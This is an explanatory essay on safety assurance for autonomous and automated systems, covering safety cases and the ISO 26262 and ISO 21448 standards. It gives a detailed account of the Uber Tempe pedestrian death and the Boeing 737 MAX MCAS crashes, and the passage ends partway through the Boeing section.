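# Fatal accidents after overconfident safety assurance of autonomous systems, and the limits of design-time evidence

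## What a safety judgement rests on, and when it is overconfident

Safety assurance means producing justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers do this for airliners, nuclear reactors, railways and medical devices, and more recently for cars that steer and brake themselves. Much of the work has to happen before release, because someone must approve the system before passengers, patients or pedestrians encounter it. The approver then has only design-time evidence, which is everything known about the system's safety before release: analyses, simulations, tests, reviews and the assumptions behind them.

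Sometimes approving a system turns out to be a mistake and people die. A self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. These accidents alone don't show whether the people who approved the systems were overconfident. Overconfident assurance is a safety judgement stated more strongly than the evidence available at the time supported, so recognising it requires knowing what the judgement rested on.

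### From hazards to a decision

The process usually starts with hazard analysis, in which engineers search systematically for the ways the system could hurt someone, called hazards, and rate how severe each would be. The ratings help determine how unlikely a failure must be. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) explains that under US aviation rules, a "catastrophic" failure condition, one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, must be "extremely improbable". Official guidance offers a figure of about one in a billion per flight hour as an aid to judgement. For the next severity level down, the figure is one in ten million. The rating also determines how much checking the software gets. At the top level, the developer must meet 71 objectives, and people independent of the development team must do the assurance for 33 of them. At the next level, there are 69 objectives,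 21 of which require this independence.

With the hazards rated, the developer sets requirements, writes a specification of how the system will meet them, builds the system and tests it. Rushby reduces what assurance has to justify to four claims:

1. The requirements capture what the customer wants, including unspoken wishes such as "don't hurt me".
2. The assumptions describe the world correctly.
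3. The specification satisfies the requirements, given the assumptions.
4. The finished system satisfies the specification, given the assumptions.

Engineers can do much to check the last two claims, because this means comparing documents and code with one another, which software can partly do. The claims about wishes and about the world are harder to check, because this means comparing a document with something that is not a document, and the 71 objectives for aircraft software do not cover them. A product can therefore pass every test of its code against its specification and still kill someone because one listed assumption is false.

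Some of those assumptions concern the environment. For automated vehicles, these are called the operational design domain, which covers the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. A shuttle bus's domain might be mapped streets in one district, below 25 mph, in dry daylight. Other assumptions concern people, such as that a driver will keep watching the road or that a pilot will recognise a fault within a few seconds. These are easy to write down but hard to test, because test subjects know they are being tested and real users get bored.

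The Federal Aviation Administration makes the final safety judgement for an American airliner, relying heavily on the manufacturer's own work. American carmakers largely certify their own products.

### The safety case

In many industries, the developer must set out its reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

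Hawkins illustrates the form with an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". "Adequately safe" means that the developer has reduced every hazard as far as is reasonably practicable, and "routine use" means use as the user's guide describes it. The argument then makes a smaller claim about each of the pump's three hazards (blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection), and each of these claims needs its own support.

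Hawkins's example of low blood sugar as a hazard can be taken one step further. The claim is that the pump will not deliver a dangerous overdose. The argument is that it measures each dose and stops at a limit, and the evidence might be a thousand bench tests in which it stopped every time. The assumption is that the nurse has entered the right drug concentration. If the pump is loaded with insulin at twice the expected strength, it will stop at the correct volume but deliver double the dose. The bench test results would be genuine, but they would not rule out this error. Engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason like this, which would undermine a claim if it were true.

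A safety case of this sort supports its conclusion only with some degree of probability. Rushby gives a simple formula for how the parts combine:

P(failure) = P(failure, if the system has a fault) × (1 − P(no fault))

Here a fault is any breach of the four claims listed above, including a false assumption. Careful design and analysis raise confidence that there is no fault, while testing bounds how often any fault would lead to failure. More of one can make up for less of the other. According to Rushby, early nuclear regulators gave no credit for careful design and required enough random testing to show fewer than one failure in a thousand demands. If they had accepted 90% confidence that the protection system had no faults, tests showing fewer than one failure in a hundred demands would have given the same overall figure with far less testing. This works only if the 90% confidence is justified,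 and nobody measures that number directly. It expresses a belief about the quality of the analysis, which can easily be overconfident.

### Why learned perception weakens the evidence

Traditional safety engineering for cars looks for malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a bug in the code. The relevant standard, ISO 26262, is based on the assumption that a function is safe as long as it works as designed. That was reasonable for an airbag but is much less so for a car that has to work out from camera images what is in front of it, because such a car can do something dangerous with every part in working order. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers these hazards. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), as it is titled, notes that the problem is particularly relevant to machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of rules written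 by a programmer.

ISO 21448 distinguishes two ways a system can be unsafe without malfunctioning. An insufficiency of specification means the description of what the system should do is incomplete or wrong. The draft standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2021), gives the example of a car that cannot handle uncommon road signs because the specification left them out. A performance insufficiency means the description is adequate but the system does not meet it.

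When a car fails to respond to a mattress lying on a motorway, its specification is insufficient if nobody wrote down that it must respond to objects lying flat on the road. If that requirement was written down but the camera software mistook the mattress for a shadow, the car's performance is insufficient. More testing may well expose the camera's weakness, but it is unlikely to expose the missing requirement, because engineers draw up the tests from the same incomplete list of requirements.

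Both problems get worse in open environments such as city streets. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) describes a gap in specification between what people intend and what they manage to write down. A human driver has a tacit understanding of what counts as sensible driving, but the developer of an automated car has to turn "avoid collisions" into measurable properties, such as the share of pedestrians that the software detects, and may discover only in use which properties mattered. Assumptions about the domain that were accurate at release can also become false as the streets change.

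A trained model may respond unpredictably to unfamiliar inputs or give different outputs for nearly identical images. Burton and Herd consider some remaining errors inevitable in any realistic application. Under Rushby's formula, the developer then cannot claim confidence that the system is free of faults, so the safety judgement depends entirely on how often the errors lead to failure.

That rate is hard to establish from tests. A developer can measure the share of test cases that the system gets wrong, but safety depends on the share it will get wrong on the road, where nobody knows exactly how common each situation is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in ordinary conditions and one in 10 on wet nights. If wet nights make up 1% of the test cases, the measured miss rate is about 0.2%. If they make up 10% of the cases on the road, the same detector's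 actual miss rate is about 1.1%, more than five times higher. Burton and Herd call the difference between the estimated and the actual rate the assurance gap, and they argue that statistics alone cannot close it, because statistics depend on assumptions about which situations occur and how often.

ISO 21448 gives developers a method for narrowing the gap. They search for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a weakness, and for each one they either change the design or restrict where the system may operate. They must then argue that the conditions they have not found are rare enough. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, object that the standard offers no guidance on setting a numerical criterion for "rare enough", and that for complex systems some unknown conditions will always remain. Restricting the domain helps, because a slow shuttle on a few mapped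 streets is far easier to assess than a car that may go anywhere. But the developer then needs evidence that the vehicle will stay inside the domain and that the domain matches its description.

### When a wrong judgement is an overconfident one

Nobody who approves a system claims that it carries zero risk. The draft of ISO 21448 includes, as an example of an acceptance criterion, a rate of one accident per so many kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. A system released on that basis may well have accidents, and as long as they come no more often than the criterion allows, the judgement was correct. A death alone is therefore no proof of overconfidence. An accident counts as evidence of overconfident assurance only if all four of these conditions hold:

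1. The safety judgement relied on a particular claim or assumption.
2. That claim or assumption was false.
3. Someone could have known that it was false, or nobody had checked it.
4. Its falsity contributed to the deaths.

The third condition guards against hindsight. A weak assumption looks obvious after a crash, so the judgement should be assessed against the evidence available beforehand. If a developer tested an assumption seriously and it still failed unexpectedly, the judgement was wrong but not overconfident. A judgement that rested on an unexamined assumption was too strong, whether or not anyone later died. The fourth condition requires only a contributing cause, because fatal accidents rarely have a single cause.

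A crash in Katy, Texas, shows how a death involving an automated system can fall short of this standard. On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 on a residential street with a 30 mph limit went straight where the road required a right turn. It hit a house and killed Martha Avila, 76, who was standing in the front room. *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026) reported that the driver told police Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) was on. Despite its name, this product is driver assistance. It steers and brakes, but a human driver must supervise it and remains responsible. An automated driving system, by contrast, performs the whole driving task within its operational design domain.

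The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published the first official findings on 15 July in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). Its investigators confirmed that the driver had engaged the system. The car's data showed that the driver had overridden it before the crash by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and that the car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

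The driver controlled the car's speed by pressing the accelerator. This evidence therefore does not show that Tesla wrongly believed its software could handle a residential street, or that such a belief contributed to the death.

The crash might still meet all four conditions if Tesla made a different assumption, that drivers always intend a full press of the accelerator, and never examined whether it was true. Drivers sometimes press the wrong pedal, and under ISO 21448, developers should consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, including confusion over whether a function is on or off. But the NTSB has not said why the driver pressed the pedal and has published nothing about what Tesla assumed or checked.

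So the Katy crash does not pass the test on present evidence, but that does not clear Tesla. According to the headline on Condon's article, investigators found that a human was steering, but the NTSB's published finding concerns the accelerator, and the agency described every aspect of the crash as still under investigation. The courts have not settled the matter either. Police arrested the driver on a manslaughter charge, according to ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026). Avila's family is suing both the driver and the company. The Next Web's *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (2026) compares the family's argument to the one behind a $243 million verdict in Florida the year before.

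### The accidents

Older accidents are better documented, and the table lists the main ones. The Therac-25, the Patriot and the flight-control software of the 737 MAX followed rules that programmers had written, so they are not evidence about machine learning itself, but people judged them safe in much the same way as AI-based systems. The Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, is included only because of its safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review of its loss, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded, as Hawkins recounts, that a competent one would have prevented the accident.

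| Date | System | Deaths | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–1987 | Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, United States and Canada | At least 3 | Software carried over from earlier machines could do the work of hardware safety locks |
| 25 February 1991 | Patriot missile battery, Dhahran, Saudi Arabia | 28 | A battery would not run for many hours without a restart |
| 2 September 2006 | Nimrod XV230, Afghanistan (safety case only) | 14 | The safety case had found the aircraft's main dangers |
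| 7 May 2016, 23 March 2018, 1 March 2019 | Tesla Autopilot, three crashes in Florida and California | 3 | Drivers would keep watching the road and would use the system only where it was suitable |
| 18 March 2018 | Uber test car, Tempe, Arizona | 1 | Pedestrians would cross at crosswalks, and the operator would catch the software's errors |
| 29 October 2018, 10 March 2019 | Boeing 737 MAX, Indonesia and Ethiopia | 346 | Pilots would recognise and correct an unwanted nose-down command within seconds |

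## Situations the design did not provide for: the Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

In early 2018, Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which was developing the company's self-driving software, kept 40 modified Volvo XC90s in Tempe. Each car drove itself along mapped routes while an employee in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over if something went wrong. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, one of these cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue.

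Investigators found no mechanical defect in the car, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and the automated driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. The car was also within its operational design domain, in which Uber allowed testing at up to 45 mph on mapped urban and rural roads, day or night, in anything short of heavy rain or snow. The road was dry that evening and the street lights were on. Apart from its trouble recognising Herzberg, the car behaved as its designers intended.

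### The last six seconds

The car sensed its surroundings with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted where the object would go. The table is based on the NTSB's reconstruction from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label given to Herzberg | Predicted path, or the car's response |
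|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary, out of the car's way |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, out of the car's way |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, out of the car's way |
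| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; collision imminent; braking held back for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Bicycle | The operator turns the steering wheel |

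The car slowed slightly in the final seconds only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

### Why the software did not predict that she would cross

The software based its predictions partly on goals. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal, such as crossing the road, to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that such a person would cross by extrapolating from their movement, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

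The software never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian, so its failure to assign pedestrians a goal of jaywalking cannot have been the whole problem. In one passage, the NTSB attributes the wrong labels to the absence of a crosswalk. In another, it says that the software could identify pedestrians but did not give them a goal of jaywalking. On either reading, a different rule contributed much to the failure. Whenever the software changed an object's label, it discarded the object's tracking history, the record of where the object had been.

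Without earlier positions, the software could not work out how fast or in which direction Herzberg was moving, and it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to form, the software also applied that label's goal and predicted that the "vehicle" or "bicycle" would travel along its lane. Both predictions placed her outside the car's path, but she was walking steadily towards it. In *Death By Uber 1*, a human-factors analysis of the crash, Green calculates that she covered about 35 feet in the 5.6 seconds, or 6.3 feet per second. Two positions recorded a second apart would have shown the sideways movement, regardless of her label.

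Under ISO 21448, the unstable labels were a performance insufficiency, because the software was meant to recognise pedestrians and failed to. The discarded history and the missing goal were insufficiencies of specification. Even with much better object recognition, the car would still have discarded the history of any object it relabelled.

The changing labels could also have been a warning. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022), an article on governing conflicting goals in autonomous vehicles, argues that a car should be able to reason about how inaccurate its own perception is. There were no other cars on the road, so slowing down to gain time would probably have been safe. Uber's software had no such response, and an object it could not identify affected the car's speed only if it lay directly in the car's path.

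### Why the car did not brake

The software did not register an imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, when two further design decisions took effect. Both applied to emergencies, which Uber defined as situations where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. This rate of change is called "jerk", and limiting it keeps a car from lurching.

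In an emergency, the software held back its braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber told the NTSB it was worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for something that was not there. That was a reasonable worry with experimental software. In 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber's test cars had in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, although the NTSB does not say whether needless braking caused any of them. But the car did not alert the operator when the second began, so an operator who had not already noticed the danger would not learn of it until the second was over.

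If the hazard was still there after that second, the software calculated whether braking within its limits could prevent the collision. If so, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It would not brake hard merely to make a collision less severe, even if it was only slightly too late to avoid one.

### The braking distances

When the radar first detected Herzberg, the car was about 350 feet away, or 107 metres. At 44 mph, which is 19.7 metres per second, the distance needed to stop at a constant 7 m/s² is:

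v² / 2a = 19.7² / (2 × 7) ≈ 28 metres

That leaves out the jerk limit. If deceleration can increase by only 5 m/s² each second, it takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum of 7 m/s². In that time the car travels about 25 metres and slows to 14.8 m/s, and it then needs another 16 metres to stop. The total is about 41 metres, well under half the distance available at detection.

The car could still have stopped within Uber's limits until roughly 2.1 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction at any point in the preceding three and a half seconds or so would have been enough. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact at 2.5 seconds, when the software labelled Herzberg a bicycle travelling along the next lane. At 1.5 seconds, when the software labelled her an unknown object partly in the car's lane, the car was only about 28 metres away.

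At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian. Braking takes 1.4 seconds to build from zero to full strength, so the car could not have reached full braking in time. If it had started braking immediately, its deceleration would have risen to 6 m/s² and cut its speed by about 8 mph. Since the car was already slowing for its turn, it might have hit her at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. Action suppression delayed braking by one second, and the car travelled less than four metres in the remaining 0.2 seconds.

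The software treated the collision as unavoidable because of limits that Uber had chosen. Police tests found that the Volvo could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s². At that rate, a car travelling at 43 mph stops in about 21 metres, just under the 22 metres that remained. Brakes take time to reach full force, so the car might not have stopped in time even without Uber's limits on braking, but those limits removed any chance that it would.

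### How Uber removed protections

The same Volvo came from the factory with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. These worked when a person was driving and switched off whenever Uber's system took over. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands if both issued them.

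Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before it. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 runs, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at under 10 mph.

The simulation assumed perfect sensors, a straight path and a constant walking speed, and Volvo had a stake in the result. The car was also going very slightly faster at 1.4 seconds than the system's stated limit for pedestrians, 43 mph. A physical test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, makes the result more credible. Thatcham sent the same model at the same speed towards a moving dummy with a bicycle, and the car either avoided it or slowed significantly before hitting it. Volvo's system might well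 have saved Herzberg, but nobody can reliably estimate the probability.

Uber also cut the crew of each test car from two employees to one in September and October 2017. Before then, one employee sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, while the other used a laptop to follow the car's planned path and note unusual events. Uber installed a tablet that made the notes simpler to enter, and it gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. The company told the NTSB that this was an operational decision that let it put more cars on the road. The remaining operator had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet.

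Each of these decisions relied on some other protection working. Holding back the brakes and switching off Volvo's system were tolerable if the operator was watching. Sending operators out alone was tolerable if the task had become easy enough for one person. Suppose, with invented figures, that Uber's software, Volvo's braking, the operator and the second employee each independently miss one in ten of the hazards that reach them. Together they miss one hazard in 10,000. Without Volvo's braking and the second employee, the remaining two miss one in 100.

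In practice the loss may have been larger, because the protections were not independent. The NTSB describes the second employee as both another pair of eyes and a reminder of the operator's responsibilities. Removing the second employee probably made the remaining operator less attentive at a time when safety depended more on that operator's attention.

### What Uber could have known beforehand

Appicharla (2024), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, lists hindsight bias among the main limits of learning from accident reports, so the relevant evidence here is what Uber had before 18 March 2018.

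Uber had plenty of evidence that pedestrians cross roads away from crosswalks. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves. The company's training course used motorised dummies to teach operators to look out for people crossing away from crosswalks, a situation its software made no provision for. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the central reservation beside the crash site had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, along with four signs telling pedestrians not to cross there. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, noted in a statement attached to the report that over 70% of pedestrian deaths occur between intersections.

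Uber also had reason to doubt that its operators were watching the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its rule against using phones, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. More operators may have broken the rule, because although every car had a camera pointing at the operator, supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the Tempe operator before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

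According to Green, who draws on Lauren Smiley's reporting in *Wired*, some employees worried that boredom would distract people working alone and proposed random checks of the camera recordings. A few days before Herzberg died, at least one supervisor urged the company to bring back the second employee, because cars with one occupant often returned from tests with damage.

The crash therefore meets all four conditions for overconfident assurance. In deciding to test at 45 mph with one person on board, Uber relied on the operator to catch the software's errors, including errors involving pedestrians who crossed where the software was not designed to anticipate them. That reliance was misplaced, evidence against it was available inside the company, and its failure contributed to the death.

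Part of the explanation is that assessing the risk was nobody's main job. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also the safety manager. Arizona did not require a plan either, because companies did not have to apply to test a self-driving car with a person inside. The NTSB urged the state to close this gap.

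### What Uber changed, and what its simulation showed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. When testing resumed on 20 December 2018, it was on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Uber had reversed each of the decisions described above:

- The software could now predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, and it kept an object's tracking history when the label changed.
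- It no longer held back emergency braking, and it would brake hard even if this would only soften a collision. The jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³, so that braking at 7 m/s² took 0.35 seconds to build up instead of 1.4.
- Volvo's warning and emergency braking stayed on. Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system would control the brakes.
- Each car again carried two people, and a new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

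Uber and Volvo had considered their two systems incompatible, but they made them compatible within nine months once they had a strong enough reason.

Uber also replayed the crash in simulation with a version of its software from September 2018. The new software correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross into the car's path and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact, which prevented the collision in the simulation. This result is consistent with the car's stopping distance, which was less than half of 88 metres.

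The simulation is weak evidence that the new software was safe, because Uber ran it itself, on a single scenario that its engineers already knew in detail. It supports the explanation of why Herzberg died, but gives little evidence of how the software would handle the next situation that nobody had thought of. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that the software also contained changes not listed above, so the result does not show which changes made the difference.

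A simulation of one real emergency also cannot measure false alarms, which were the reason for holding back the brakes. Uber reported that false alarms had not increased since it removed action suppression, but this was in tests at up to 25 mph. A car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 metres from that speed, compared with 28 from 44 mph, so the software can wait longer before it has to brake hard. It was still unknown whether false alarms would have stayed rare at 45 mph.

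### The dispute over blame

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the failure of the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to monitor the road because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, probably while impaired by methamphetamine, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

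There is substantial evidence that Vasquez was distracted. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 23 times in the last three minutes. Her phone account was streaming a television show for the whole trip. The NTSB found that she looked up about one second before impact, while the police put it at half a second (Sperling, 2018, *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming 'The Voice' on Hulu*).

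It is less certain what Vasquez was looking at, because the phone was out of the camera's view. She told the NTSB that she had been using the tablet, but it logged no input at that time. Her lawyers later said she was reading a staff messaging program on a work phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

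The NTSB calculated that an operator watching the road would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking, and concluded that this was probably enough to prevent the crash. Tempe police also judged the crash avoidable. Green, in *Death By Uber Part 2*, rejects the police finding, arguing that their visibility test was misconceived and that the police applied reaction times for ordinary drivers to a person supervising a machine. The visibility test does look generous, since an officer approached the scene at 5 mph, looking for a colleague who was standing in for Herzberg. The NTSB's estimate is more careful because it allows for the bend in the road before the crash site, but it also assumes an alert operator, which someone on a 73rd lap may not be.

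Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that the NTSB correctly described how uneventful laps wear down a supervisor's vigilance, then inexplicably named the supervisor as the cause. The NTSB's leaders did not blame her alone. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority (Insurance Journal, 2019).

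Vasquez broke a rule she knew about, and it is reasonable to hold her responsible for that. But Uber had designed the car to depend on her attention when its software failed. If her lapse was the probable cause, the weakest part of Uber's safety judgement was the assumption that an operator would catch the software's errors. The NTSB's ranking of causes did not settle liability, because the agency does not assign legal fault and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

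Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. The Yavapai County Attorney had taken the case because of a potential conflict of interest in the county where Herzberg died, and in March 2019 found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, KQED reported. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer told the court that Uber shared the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee, and the prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", according to NHPR.

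Uber settled with Herzberg's family out of court. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on modelling responsibility for AI-based systems, calls the settlement a missed opportunity because no court decided how far a developer is liable when its automated car and the human supervising it both fail.

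## Hazards rated too low: the Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Uber tested its cars without a formal safety plan, in a state that did not require one, but Boeing had to take the 737 MAX through FAA certification, which lasted almost five years and ended with approval in March 2017. Within about two years, two of the aircraft had crashed after a flight-control function repeatedly forced the nose down. Boeing had analysed that function, rated the danger of a misfire and tested one with pilots in a simulator.

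### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing wanted larger, more efficient engines to compete with Airbus, but the existing engines already hung only 17 inches above the ground. Boeing therefore mounted the new ones higher and further forward, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation.

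The move changed how the aircraft handled when its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. If that angle gets too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. Near a stall, engine thrust now tended to push the nose up further. In a tight, high-speed turn that manufacturers must demonstrate to the FAA, pilots also felt the control column slacken when it should have resisted smoothly.

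Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, found them inadequate and turned to software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small adjustable wing at the tail. Pilots normally adjust, or trim, the stabiliser with switches on the control wheel so that they do not have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS was active only when a pilot was flying manually with the wing flaps fully retracted. If the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches, but if the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

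The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. MCAS used one of them at a time, alternating between flights, and did not compare the two. If the sensor in use stuck at a high reading, MCAS would repeatedly push the nose down in ordinary flight. The House Committee cites Bloomberg's count of at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which ground equipment or birds damaged angle-of-attack sensors on US aircraft.

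### The two flights

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right. As the nose lifted, the captain's stick shaker began rattling the control column to warn of a stall. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings also disagreed with the first officer's. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for 10 seconds. The crew trimmed the nose back up, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. Extending the flaps stopped MCAS for almost two minutes. After the crew retracted them again, it activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but only partly for the last few. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A different crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight and landed safely.

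On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees higher than the reading from the right. The stick shaker started, and after the flaps were retracted, MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds. The captain used trim to reverse part of this movement. After MCAS activated a second time, the crew discussed the two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, and the flight data indicate that they used them.

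Disconnecting the stabiliser motor was the right procedure for a runaway stabiliser, but it left the nose trimmed down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. They could now adjust the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand, which gets harder as speed and the trim error increase. The data show two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, so someone had probably switched the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS activated again and the aircraft dived. All 157 people on board died.

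### What a severity rating decides

The table gives the customary limit on how often a failure may occur under each of the three relevant severity ratings. The last column applies each limit to a hypothetical fleet of 400 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year.

| Rating | Effect of the failure | Limit per flight hour | In the invented fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Less control, less redundancy or more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | 12 times a year |
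| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, possibly with a few deaths | 1 in 10 million | Once in about 8 years |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | Once in about 830 years |

A further rule for the worst class is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The House Committee quotes this rule from FAA guidance for small aeroplanes, and the guidance for airliners has an equivalent "fail-safe" principle.

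Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", even if MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could. This rating made a single sensor acceptable. If a sensor stuck at a high reading once in 100,000 flight hours (an invented figure), it would just meet the limit for a major failure, but would fail 100 times too often for a hazardous one. If MCAS acted only when both sensors agreed, and they failed independently, both would go wrong in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out a single sensor whatever its failure rate. According to AirInsight, Indonesia's accident investigators concluded that the "major" rating also meant Boeing did not have to analyse the failure more rigorously.

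Boeing did rate the same failure as "hazardous" during extreme manoeuvres. It met the limit of one in 10 million partly by counting how seldom airliners fly that way, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the findings of a team that the FAA assembled from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Boeing put the chance of being in such a manoeuvre at one in 1,000, so MCAS itself could misfire as often as once in 10,000:

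1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

The team objected that the one-in-1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests, and that using it to show compliance with this safety rule was not standard practice. The multiplication also makes sense only if the same misfire is much less serious in ordinary flight, so the safety of the single sensor depended on the "major" rating being right.

### How Boeing tested the rating

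Boeing checked the rating by putting pilots in an engineering simulator and moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column get heavier. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to know how pilots would respond to the movement, whatever its cause.

But the cause affects what else happens in the cockpit. Boeing did not simulate a faulty sensor, so its pilots felt no stick shaker and saw no warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews of both accident flights had all of these, and the Ethiopian crew also had a general caution alert. Boeing's written safety assessment left out these effects too. The sessions tested the much easier problem of recognising a moving stabiliser when nothing else was wrong.

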